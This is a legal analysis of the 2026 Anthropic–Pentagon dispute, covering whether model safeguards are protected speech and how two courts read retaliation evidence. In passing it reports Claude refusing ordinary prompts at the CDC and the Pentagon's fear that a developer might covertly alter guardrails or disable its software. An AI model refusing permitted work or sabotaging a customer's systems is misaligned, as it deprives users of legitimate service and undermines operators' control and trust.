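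Roberts also thought that turning recruiters away conveyed little by itself. Someone who saw a recruiter interviewing students off campus could not tell whether the school disapproved of the military, the school had run out of rooms, or the recruiter had chosen to meet there. Roberts saw the need for the school to explain as strong evidence that the exclusion was not inherently expressive.

A usage restriction does a little better on this test. A clause that bans mass surveillance of Americans at least shows what the developer will not support, but it doesn't show why. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons rested largely on doubts about Claude's reliability. Another developer might adopt the same clause out of pacifism or because its insurer required it.

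Words can also carry out an act without being protected as speech. Roberts's example was a law against racial discrimination in hiring, which can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". A court could similarly hold that the government may insist that a usage restriction not bind it, while the developer remains free to publish the same sentence as a statement of its beliefs.

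*Arkansas Times v. Waldrip* (2022) is closer to an AI contract because it concerned ordinary purchases by a state. Arkansas required companies with public contracts worth $1,000 or more to certify that they were not boycotting Israel or cut their price by a fifth. The Arkansas Times, a Little Rock newspaper that sold advertising to a state college, was not boycotting Israel but refused to sign. The full Eighth Circuit ruled for the state, with one judge dissenting. It read the law as covering only commercial decisions, such as whom to buy from, and reasoned that outsiders cannot interpret these decisions unless the company explains them. The newspaper could still criticise Israel and the law. The court saw no conflict with *AOSI*, the case about the pledge against prostitution, because signing the certificate did not endorse anything.

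*Waldrip* is a good precedent for the Pentagon because the Arkansas condition reached further than an "all lawful uses" term. It governed the newspaper's dealings with other businesses, whereas the Pentagon's term concerned the use of a product the department was paying for. But the decision binds federal courts only in the seven states of the Eighth Circuit. Judges in Kansas, Arizona and Texas had blocked similar laws, drawing on *Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court protected a civil-rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. Even under their reasoning, a developer would have to show that its clause resembles a boycott. People usually organise boycotts in public to draw attention to a grievance, and most contract clauses have no such purpose.

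Anthropic's lawyers tried to set it apart from ordinary vendors by pointing out that it is a public-benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose. They cited *Hobby Lobby* (2014), in which the justices recognised that such companies often have ethical missions. One reply, found in Dorf's essay, is that Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, relied chiefly on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, not on free speech, when it objected to paying for certain contraceptives. That statute protects religious exercise, which includes conduct, and Congress has not given the same general protection to companies with secular moral objections.

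Under current law, the government has the better argument about contract terms. A developer can claim speech protection for its statements about a restriction, but it will struggle to persuade a court that the restriction itself is speech.

### Safeguards as editorial choices

The argument about training is stronger. FIRE and its allies based it on how Anthropic makes Claude. Employees write a set of principles, called a constitution, and train the model to evaluate and revise its answers against it. They train Claude, for example, to refuse all requests for child exploitation material. The groups argued that Claude's values are therefore choices made by people at Anthropic, and that making Claude express ideas Anthropic rejects is "classic compelled speech". They compared forcing a developer to remove a model's safeguards with telling a newspaper which articles to print.

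The Supreme Court first held compelled speech unconstitutional in *Barnette* (1943), ruling that public schools could not make children salute the flag. Later cases extended this protection to people who assemble or produce speech for others. In *Hurley* (1995), a veterans' group that ran Boston's St Patrick's Day parade refused to let a gay, lesbian and bisexual Irish-American group march behind its own banner. Massachusetts courts ordered the organisers to admit the group under the state's anti-discrimination law, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Although the organisers had let in almost anyone and their parade had no clear theme, Justice David Souter wrote that a speaker does not need a single, easily stated message to deserve protection. That reasoning helps an AI developer, whose model answers questions about everything from tax to poetry and has no message in the ordinary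 sense.

FIRE relied most on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social-media companies could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of what the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to choose and order the posts in a feed, even though other people wrote the posts and software does the sorting. A developer seems at least as involved in what its model produces, since Anthropic's training shapes every sentence Claude generates, while Facebook does not write its users' posts.

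Only one of the main precedents concerns a seller that makes something new for each customer. In *303 Creative* (2023), Lorie Smith, a Colorado web designer, planned to make wedding websites and feared that state law would require her to make them for same-sex couples. The Supreme Court ruled for her, 6–3. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, explains that the majority called the websites "pure speech" because they would contain original words, images and artwork celebrating a couple's story. Özden did not endorse the result but applied it to Claude, describing Claude's constitution as a detailed statement of values, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell, and much more than a list of technical safety settings.

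Dorf had allowed for this argument in his essay on the animal traps. Traps are machines, he wrote, but language models are "in a sense built out of expression", so a demand for a custom model might raise a claim under *303 Creative*. He didn't think he knew enough about the technology to judge whether the claim should succeed. He also noted that Anthropic had not made the claim in its complaint.

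Courts have treated computer code as speech since the 1990s, when the government restricted the export of encryption software. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, but the full court later withdrew that opinion. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

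The closest test of whether the government can make a company write code came in 2016, when a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to create software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. One of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, had used the phone. Apple objected, partly because it said the order compelled its engineers to speak. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the request before any court ruled on that argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) described the Anthropic case as an attempt to coerce a company into rewriting its code for the government's purposes. That describes Apple's situation better, because the Pentagon's term did not require any new software.

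### Safeguards as product functions

The best objection to FIRE's argument also comes from the code cases. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted online a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, but it upheld an order to take the program down because code also makes machines do things, and Congress had targeted what this program did. On that approach, even if a safeguard counts as speech, a court would still ask whether the government objects to what the model expresses or to what it does.

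Some of a model's refusals are much more expressive than others. If a developer trains its model not to write propaganda for a political party, the refusal looks like an editor's decision. If it trains the model not to search location records for named individuals, the refusal looks more like a lock. FIRE's own illustration involves a functional refusal of this second kind. The groups imagined the Pentagon asking Claude to identify targets, choose weapons and launch missiles without human involvement. That is a good reason to want a safeguard, but launching a missile is not speech. The government would be forcing Anthropic to supply part of a weapon, and a manufacturer's objection to that is closer to the case of Dorf's traps than to that of the flag salute. The groups have a stronger example in a safeguard that stops Claude from monitoring social media for criticism of the government and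 unmasking anonymous critics, although even there the critics' speech is more obviously at risk than Anthropic's.

Another objection is that humans may not have chosen much of the output. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but asked about a company whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualify. She doubted that a person with First Amendment rights would have made an expressive choice about each post. FIRE answered that Anthropic supplies Claude with "human editorial directions", a phrase from *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit left in force most of a California law limiting addictive social-media feeds.

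Anthropic has a fairly good response to Barrett. Its employees wrote down the values they wanted its models to have, in much more detail than a one-line instruction to remove hateful material. But training also produces refusals that nobody intended. Anthropic worked to fix the refusals that the CDC encountered in 2025, so it would be strange to call them the company's considered opinion.

The only well-known ruling on chatbot output left open whether that output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its characters. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output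 was speech. She allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those alleging a defective app design, but let the company argue that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot produced. The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) says that Conway avoided the issue and argues that existing principles protect many chatbot outputs. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) mocks doubts about whether "words strung together" are speech, and compares the alarm over chatbots to earlier panics about new media. These criticisms are reasonable when a court hesitates to treat a chatbot's essay on politics as speech, but they are less helpful with a model that sorts phone records, since it may produce few words.

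Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* describes a discussion in which one participant warned that treating language models as protected speakers would force courts to apply strict scrutiny to ordinary rules, including safety requirements, labels on synthetic content and limits on deceptive election deepfakes. FIRE's brief in the Pentagon case asked for strict scrutiny. If a developer won by arguing that its safeguards are speech, the ruling would therefore help a developer without safeguards resist a law requiring them, which some of Anthropic's supporters in 2026 might not want.

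Courts could treat the written constitution and the trained model differently. An article in Lawfare described an AI constitution as both a published statement of a company's values and a working control mechanism, and urged First Amendment scholars to study whether the amendment protects it. The published document is easy to classify, because a government that ordered Anthropic to rewrite its statement of values would be dictating a company's opinions. It is harder to say whether the same protection covers the document's use in training, but *Corley* suggests that it does only in part.

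### The order against "woke AI"

The government has already made demands about what models express. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when people ask it for facts. It must also be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, so developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to avoid, and it cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

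The order's terms are milder than its title suggests. A vendor can comply by disclosing its model's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question), its specifications or its test results. The order also allows for technical limits and permits exceptions for national-security systems. But a vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the breach within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for the removal of its model.

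The Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable-use policy, documentation about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. So the office assumed that vendors would have usage policies, while the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's.

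In his January memorandum, Hegseth objected to some kinds of model training and some contract terms, and treated the two as separate issues. He said that the Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and ordered officials to develop tests of objectivity for use in purchasing. In the same passage, he rejected usage policies that limit lawful military applications.

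These rules fit awkwardly with the government's position in court. An order against ideological answers rests on the assumption that a model's output can express its developer's political judgments. If it can, FIRE's claim that training is an expressive choice looks more plausible, at least for answers about politics and history. Government lawyers can reply that a buyer may treat bias as a defect, like errors in a textbook, without deciding whether the author had a right to write it. They can also say that the refusal to delete two contract terms is a different issue from the content of a model's answers. Both replies are sound, but the government can't easily maintain that no expression is involved when it tells a developer what its model's answers should be like.

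Even if usage restrictions and model behaviour count as speech, that alone does not make the condition unlawful. A government that buys a reference tool for its own staff may choose one it considers accurate and impartial, and reject one that lectures them. Kagan's opinion in *Moody* is less useful to a developer here, since Florida and Texas were regulating feeds that private companies offered to the public. The order makes this distinction too, since it states a reluctance to regulate models in the private market.

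The condition could still cause three problems. The word "neutral" is hard to apply, and an official might find ideology only in answers from one side. A developer that sells one model to everybody might also change the public's version to keep a federal contract. That would extend the condition well beyond the government's own use, though a vendor can probably limit this by giving agencies a separate system prompt, which costs far less than training a separate model.

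Disclosure requirements might also compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which FIRE cited, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social-media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Handing over an existing system prompt is less intrusive than that kind of reporting. A vendor would have a stronger objection if an agency made it sign a statement that its own safety rules were ideological.

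### Whose speech a government model produces

The legal answer also depends on whose speech a model's output is. FIRE argued that Claude Gov still reflects Anthropic's fundamental values "with some tweaks and accommodations". The government could reply that the tweaks matter more than FIRE suggests. Anthropic changed the model to suit the customer's mission, the customer runs it, and Anthropic cannot read the questions users ask it.

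Supreme Court decisions on government speech favour the government as buyer. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a religious group wanted to put up a monument in a Utah park that already contained a donated monument of the Ten Commandments. The justices held that the city was speaking through the monuments it chose to display, even though private donors had made them. A city that installs a chatbot on its benefits website is in a similar position, because residents who ask about housing support will take the answers as the city's, whoever trained the model.

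*303 Creative* is materially different because Colorado had agreed that people who saw Smith's wedding websites would know they were her work. Nobody who reads a classified intelligence summary from Claude Gov concludes that Anthropic believes what is in it. When an analyst asks it to translate an intercepted message, the output may not be anybody's opinion.

Some scholars would not look for a speaker at all. According to *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026), the law professors Massaro and Norton argued in 2016 and 2017 that the First Amendment protects AI-generated speech because of its value to listeners and the danger of government suppression. Their theory works well for a student who asks a chatbot about socialism, but it does little for a developer selling to the military, because the listener there is the government, which does not need the First Amendment to protect it from its own purchasing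 decisions. Members of the public who use a government chatbot do have a real interest as listeners, but they usually have no right to make an agency say something else.

A developer can answer that the compulsion happens earlier, when its engineers have to write the training examples. A speechwriter who must draft a speech she finds repugnant has a complaint even if the mayor delivers it under his own name. That seems right, and it is the best argument available to Alder, the hypothetical developer that a police department asked for a retrained model. But if the mayor only offers to hire the speechwriter, she can decline and he can hire someone more willing. The designer in *303 Creative* faced legal penalties if she declined. A developer that would lose only the sale is in a weaker position, and the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act mattered partly because using it would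 have removed the choice to decline.

Alder might have a stronger claim about the use of its name. Suppose the police department puts the retrained model on its public website under the name "Alder", and the model tells residents that the police should watch everyone who attends a protest. Readers could reasonably think Alder agrees, much as Colorado conceded that viewers would recognise Smith's work as hers. A judge could order the department to remove the name without deciding whether training a model is speech.

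## Whether speech or the refused contract term caused the exclusion

In the first weeks of 2026 Anthropic refused a contract term and publicly criticised the Pentagon's position on it. The First Amendment protects the criticism but probably not the refusal, so the company's claim depended on which of the two led officials to exclude it. Considering largely the same events, Judge Lin in California found that it was the criticism, while Judge Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit, found that it was the refusal.

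Amodei's public statement of 26 February makes the question harder because it both refused the "all lawful uses" term and explained why the term was wrong. The government acted the next day, and the timing alone cannot show whether officials were reacting to the refusal or the explanation.

In her March ruling, excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Judge Lin wrote that the record "supports an inference" of punishment for criticism in the press. In April, the D.C. Circuit panel called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted.

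### Two tests for causation

Judge Lin applied a two-stage test, essentially the one from *Mt. Healthy*. Anthropic first had to show that its protected speech was a "substantial motivating factor". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same "even without the impetus to retaliate", a phrase she took from *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), a Supreme Court case about a retaliatory prosecution.

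Katsas required Anthropic to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government had taken materially adverse action against it, and that the speech had caused the action. The extract from his opinion published in Reason shows that he readily accepted the first two points. On the third, he wrote that he could "discern no causal connection".

The choice of test matters most when officials have mixed motives and the evidence is unclear. A judge who is still unsure at the end of Judge Lin's second stage must rule against the government, while under Katsas's test the same judge must rule against the company. But Katsas found no link at all between speech and the exclusion, rather than unclear evidence or a minor role for speech. On that finding, Anthropic would have failed at Judge Lin's first stage too, so the burden of proof cannot explain much of the disagreement.

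The judges also had different speech in mind. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for its advocacy about the safe use of AI, which he described at the start of the D.C. Circuit's opinion as "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Judge Lin asked whether officials were reacting to Anthropic's "public repudiation" of the Pentagon's contracting request. Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety since its founding, but it had no contract dispute to publicize until late 2025. Officials' past tolerance of Anthropic's speech is therefore good evidence about whether they excluded it for its safety advocacy, but little evidence about whether they were reacting to the public repudiation.

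### The same evidence read twice

| Evidence | Judge Lin | Judge Katsas |
|---|---|---|
| Years of advocacy and government work | The Pentagon showed no distrust of Anthropic until the dispute became public | The Pentagon never acted against Anthropic for its advocacy in 2024 or 2025 |
| Amodei's January essay | It belonged to the public debate that officials resented | The Pentagon kept negotiating after it appeared |
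| Continued talks | They ran alongside a separate effort to punish the company publicly | Officials acted only when the talks broke down |
| Posts of 27 February | They tied the punishment to rhetoric and ideology | Hegseth was complaining about the refusal, "for all its flourishes" |
| Michael's memorandum | It was direct evidence that speech was a substantial motive | It supported a security risk, and his causation passage in Reason does not discuss its complaint about the press |
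| Michael's email of 4 March | It was hard to reconcile with his description of a hostile company | His causation passage in Reason does not discuss it |

Katsas based his argument on the timeline. In July 2025 the Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million award, although the company described its restrictions as reflecting "the very purpose" for which its founders had started it. Officials who wanted to punish Anthropic for its opinions about AI had two years to do so. That is a convincing answer to the claim that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's general views.

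Amodei's January essay is closer to the dispute, because it called for limits on AI-powered weapons in democracies while the two sides were negotiating over one such limit. The Pentagon did not retaliate when the essay appeared. Press reports about the negotiations followed in January and February, and Amodei gave the *New York Times* interview on 12 February. Twelve days later, Hegseth threatened the designation. Judge Lin pointed out that nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk, or doubted Anthropic's trustworthiness, before the talks became public.

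She also stressed that the government acted the day after Amodei's statement, but that point is weaker. The announcements of 27 February closely followed the threat Hegseth had made on the 24th, so the plan existed two days before the statement was published. Hegseth had also asked Anthropic to sign, not to stop speaking publicly. This is probably the government's best evidence. To overcome it, Anthropic has to show that the earlier publicity provoked the threat itself. The timing of the threat is consistent with that but doesn't prove it.

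### What the posts were complaining about

Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Judge Lin understood this to mean public pressure. She reasoned that nothing in the negotiations looked like strong-arming, since the private emails had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

The rest of Trump's sentence makes that reading doubtful, because he accused the company of trying to "force them to obey their Terms of Service", which is a complaint about the contract. Katsas found the same complaint in three parts of Hegseth's post: the phrase "how not to do business" with the Pentagon, the demand for unrestricted access, and the accusation that Anthropic wanted a veto.

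Other phrases are harder to explain this way. "Sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" describe how a company talks, and a company that refused the term in a short private email would have given Hegseth little reason to use them. Katsas called these statements "pungent" and wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. That rule may be sensible for a politician's speech about a decision that others reached through an ordinary process, but here the angry post was also the order to begin the process.

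Judge Lin also noted that officials announced the punishment before making the findings the statute required, which she thought made sense only as an attempt to make a public example of the company. Posting on social media is weak evidence of that motive, because this administration announces a great deal there. The order of events is stronger evidence, because an agency that feared sabotage would normally assess the risk before announcing its conclusion.

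### Michael's memorandum as evidence of motive

The best evidence for Anthropic is the memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March to justify the designation. He complained of the company's hostility in the press, wrote that it had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon, and cited public statements by Amodei and others as grounds for distrust. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called such references "direct evidence" of motive. Plaintiffs in retaliation cases seldom have such evidence. For example, the minutes of the Kansas commissioners who ended Umbehr's contract never mentioned his newspaper columns.

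Judge Lin said that the memorandum relied "principally" on the publicity. That seems too strong, since Michael listed the refused terms first and the publicity third. But she needed only to find that the publicity was a motivating factor, and a reason that an official gives in the document justifying a decision normally is one, even if he gives three others.

Bot Mutiny identifies three parts of the memorandum that the D.C. Circuit majority used: the refusal, Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", and the episode in which an executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude. According to media reports that Anthropic put into the record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software firm, about the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic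 would make its software stop working.

The judges also disagreed about this episode. Katsas described it as a dispute over whether the contractual limits barred the use of Claude in the operation. Judge Lin thought the record too thin to show what the executive had been questioning, and Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. If Katsas's description is right, the Pentagon had a reason for concern that did not depend on anything Anthropic said to the press.

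The government can also answer the passages about publicity by arguing that an agency may use a supplier's speech as evidence about the supplier without punishing the speech. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use a defendant's words to prove motive in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). If a developer's chief executive published an article promising to sabotage military models, nobody would expect the Pentagon to ignore it. On this account, Michael treated the press campaign as a sign that Anthropic was unreliable.

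Amodei's public statements did not suggest sabotage. He said openly what the company would not agree to, while a saboteur would more likely hide his intentions. Judge Lin found that the government had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had interfered with operations or planned to. Without such a basis, it is hard to tell whether the government distrusted Anthropic or disliked its criticism.

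The government also relied in court on the angry memo that Amodei sent to employees on 27 February. In it he accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies" and wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, backing AI regulation and holding to its red lines. Such a memo might well make a customer lose trust in a supplier, but the news site published it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, and Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that officials had seen it earlier.

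### Whether the Pentagon would have done it anyway

The government argued that if Anthropic had refused the term "without making any public statements", the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk. Judge Lin rejected this argument for three reasons.

She relied first on the government's later argument that Anthropic might secretly alter its next model. The government's lawyers wrote that the Pentagon feared this "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She reasoned that, if so, signing the contract on 27 February would not have removed the concern, and the government had in effect conceded that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the term.

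This is doubtful as an account of what would have happened in February. Hegseth had offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed, and there is little reason to think he would have designated a company that had just given him what he wanted. The filing casts more doubt on the lawyers' later explanation. Either the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing the term, in which case the fear of hidden changes was not the real reason, or it acted on that fear, in which case the refusal was not decisive.

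The D.C. Circuit's ruling has the same tension. The majority upheld the designation under the statute partly because Anthropic can shape each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Anthropic could still have shaped new versions after signing the contract. But when the majority rejected the First Amendment claim, it said the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic would not sign. These positions can be consistent if a refusal is a warning about what the developer may do next, since a company that insists on a limit has more reason to train it into a model than one that has agreed to drop it. This is plausible, but the Pentagon would have to explain why the limits had not been such a warning during the previous two years.

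Judge Lin's second reason was those two years of clearances and praise. The government cited one email to show that trust had broken down in the private talks. In it, Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and a need for trust, but Judge Lin found that he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

Her third reason concerned the government's argument that officials angry about speech would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic went public. Judge Lin thought the record showed Michael trying to close a deal by email while Hegseth and Trump punished the company in public. She accepted that the Pentagon might have "quietly made a deal" afterwards, but thought this made the punishment look more retaliatory. If officials would have contracted with Anthropic on 4 March, it is hard to believe they saw it as a saboteur on 3 March.

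The emails also fit the explanation that Hegseth used the designation as leverage. He threatened it to get the term, imposed it when Anthropic refused, and left Michael to get Anthropic to sign. If so, the Pentagon's fear of sabotage was not genuine, but the dispute was still about the contract. Anthropic would then lose its retaliation claim but have a good argument that Hegseth had misused the statute. Some of the public language counts against this explanation. Hegseth announced that "this decision is final", and Trump promised never to do business with Anthropic again, which negotiators who want a signature do not usually do.

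### The Ninth Circuit's decision in *AFGE v. Trump*

Judge Lin also had to deal with a recent decision by the Ninth Circuit, her own appeals court, that favoured the government. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), unions of federal workers challenged an executive order that removed many agencies from collective bargaining on national-security grounds. They said Trump had issued it to punish them for opposing him, and pointed to hostile remarks in talking points that the White House released with the order. The court held that the remarks were not enough, because the order had a legitimate basis in national security and the government would have issued it even without animus.

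Judge Lin distinguished Anthropic's case from the union case on two grounds. In the union case, the hostile words accompanied the order, whereas Trump and Hegseth put theirs in the directives themselves, and Michael repeated the complaint about publicity in the memorandum supporting the designation. She also found no legitimate security reason for measures as broad as those against Anthropic.

The first ground is persuasive, particularly for the memorandum. The second is more open to dispute because it depends on a security question that the D.C. Circuit has since decided the other way, at least for the Pentagon's own systems. If the government appeals the August judgment to the Ninth Circuit, its lawyers will probably argue that the designation had a legitimate reason and that the other statements were therefore stray remarks, as in the union case.

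### How much of the split comes from the law

Some of the disagreement comes from the statutes. Section 3252, the subject of the California case, covers only risks from an "adversary". To use it, the Pentagon had to present Anthropic as hostile, and much of its evidence of hostility consisted of things the company had said. Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", and the D.C. Circuit majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Katsas wrote that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He could therefore ignore the complaints about the press and still find a lawful basis for the exclusion. The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition.

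But a lawful basis shows only that the Pentagon *could* have excluded Anthropic without considering its speech. Katsas relied on the timeline and the posts to decide whether it *would* have.

The two courts also differed in how much they deferred to the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not require the department to continue a relationship that it "viewed as" a national-security risk, which leaves the assessment of that risk largely to the department. Judge Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but held that this does not cover whether officials have violated the First Amendment. She relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), although the Supreme Court ruled for the government in that case.

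The judges also split partly because they were reviewing different actions. Judge Lin was judging Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic as well as a designation, and measures that broad look more like punishment. Trump's words about a "radical left" company were therefore directly before her, while Katsas's causation passage in Reason deals only with Hegseth's words. According to Judge Lin's order, the government's lawyers conceded at oral argument that she should view the measures as a whole, so evidence of the motive behind the broadest of them also counted against the designation.

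Both courts may therefore have been right about part of what happened. Trump may have wanted to punish a critic, and the Pentagon may have wanted a supplier that imposed no usage restrictions. Separate motives are less plausible for the two designations, because Hegseth signed both on the same day and Michael's memorandum was the main support for each. It would be strange if Anthropic's speech had influenced only one of them.

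The rest of the disagreement over the designations is about what to infer from documents, and here the stage of the case matters. Judge Lin granted summary judgment, which is proper only if no reasonable factfinder could decide for the other side. Four weeks later, two appeals judges read much of the same evidence in the government's favour. Although they were reviewing a different action, their ruling makes it harder to argue that the evidence allowed only one answer. The Ninth Circuit could prefer Judge Lin's reading and still send the question of motive to trial, where Hegseth and Michael might have to testify. But the government had the burden of proving that it would have acted anyway, and it offered Judge Lin little evidence of this beyond its lawyers' assertions.

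Katsas's conclusion has a different weakness. He found no causal connection between speech and the exclusion, so he had to treat Michael's written complaints about the press as having no influence on a decision they helped to justify. The ultimatum of 24 February would have given good support to a narrower finding, that speech was one reason among several and the refusal would have been enough without it.

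### The First Amendment argument in the rehearing petition

Anthropic challenged this part of the ruling in its 13 October petition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company argued that the majority had found no evidence of retaliatory intent despite the department's own words, and quoted Hegseth's phrases "sanctimonious rhetoric", "defective altruism" and "ideology". It added that the California court had found direct evidence that Anthropic's speech motivated the parallel designation.

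The first half of this argument would require the full court to reread a post that the panel had already considered. The second half is somewhat persuasive because both designations rested on Michael's memorandum, but Judge Lin's findings do not bind the D.C. Circuit. Appeals courts usually rehear a case to settle an important legal question or a conflict with the Supreme Court or another appeals court, and a disagreement with a trial judge about motive is neither. The petition would be stronger if the full court thought the panel had applied the wrong test, for example by not requiring the government to prove that it would have acted without the speech.

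The petition's other arguments concern the meaning of the statute and the lack of notice. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the petition's warning that companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. That warning is most alarming if Katsas was right about the cause of the exclusion. Judge Henderson similarly wrote in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk its own designation. If the full court adopted her reading of the statute, it could set aside Anthropic's designation without deciding why Hegseth signed it.

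## Where choosing a supplier ends and punishing one begins

The two courts disagreed about why officials acted against Anthropic, but nobody disputes what the officials did, which went much further than declining to buy. A government in a dispute with an AI developer can let a contract lapse, force the company to sell, or take several measures in between. The law is generally stricter on measures that reach further beyond the government's own purchases.

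### Six measures against a developer

| Measure, roughly from mildest to harshest | Law that governs it | In Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a contract lapse | A buyer's ordinary freedom, subject to the retaliation rule in *Umbehr* | Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do this |
| Ending a contract early | The contract's own terms, and *Umbehr* | Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to do this lawfully |
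| Barring the developer from all federal work | The debarment rules, the Administrative Procedure Act and the Fifth Amendment | Trump's order of 27 February |
| Barring it from subcontracts | The debarment rules, Section 3252 or Section 4713 | Hegseth's two designations |
| Barring contractors from unrelated business with it | No statute authorises this | Hegseth's post on X |
| Forcing it to supply | The Defense Production Act | Hegseth threatened this but never did it |

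The first two measures are easy for officials to take. Most federal contracts let the government end them early "for convenience", as long as it pays for the work already done.

Shutting a company out of all federal work normally requires debarment, a procedure in the government's purchasing rules. An official must have a cause, such as fraud or a serious breach of contract, and the company gets notice and a chance to answer. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years, and its stated purpose is to protect the government, not to punish. Trump's order against Anthropic gave no notice and had no end date. The *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), from TechNet and other industry groups, argued that the Pentagon had in effect debarred a company without the required process.

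Agency after agency announced that it was carrying out Trump's order, most of them within hours. In California the government's lawyers described this response as "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional AI models. That description would be fair if the Treasury, for example, had replaced Claude because its staff preferred a rival, not because the President ordered it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, forbids them to impose a sanction without legal authority. Judge Lin found that eight civilian agencies and the Pentagon had broken it.

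### Why Judge Lin called the measures regulation

The government wanted Judge Lin to apply Pickering balancing, which gives weight to officials' reasonable view of their needs as a customer. She held that it did not apply, because the measures were "an exercise of sovereign power, not contractual power".

She first considered earlier cases in which officials had ended a contract, refused to award one or stopped using a business, all of which a customer can do. The measures against Anthropic included a permanent bar from every federal agency and a ban on contractors' private dealings with the company, which she called a secondary boycott. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that Pickering does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending a contractual relationship.

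Judge Lin also thought officials meant to make a public example of Anthropic. Doing so works by frightening others, here presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. A customer who only wants a different supplier has no reason to do that, and trying to control a whole industry's conduct is what regulators do.

This reasoning is convincing for Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. It is less convincing for the Section 3252 designation, which by itself kept Anthropic out of purchases for national-security systems. A private company that stopped buying from a supplier and told its contractors not to use that supplier's parts in its products would still be acting as a customer. Judge Lin could treat the designation as part of a larger campaign because the government had conceded that she should consider the measures together. A government that issued only a designation, without the posts,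 would have a much better argument for applying Pickering.

### Why the government lost under Pickering too

Judge Lin then assumed that Pickering applied and reached the same result. The government argued that a dispute over one contract is not a matter of public concern. She replied that Anthropic had been discussing the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI.

The government also had to show that its interests as a customer outweighed Anthropic's interest in speaking. It argued that the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic because of the usage restrictions, the questions about a military operation, and the prompts that Claude refused at the CDC. It said that a supplier the Pentagon could not trust might interfere with its operations or corrupt its systems.

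Judge Lin accepted that national security is an important interest, but found that the measures went far beyond any reasonable response to a risk that was "undisputedly hypothetical". Trump's order covered agencies with no part in national security, and Hegseth's ban covered business unrelated to the military. She also thought the government's continued dealings with Anthropic were inconsistent with real fear of that risk.

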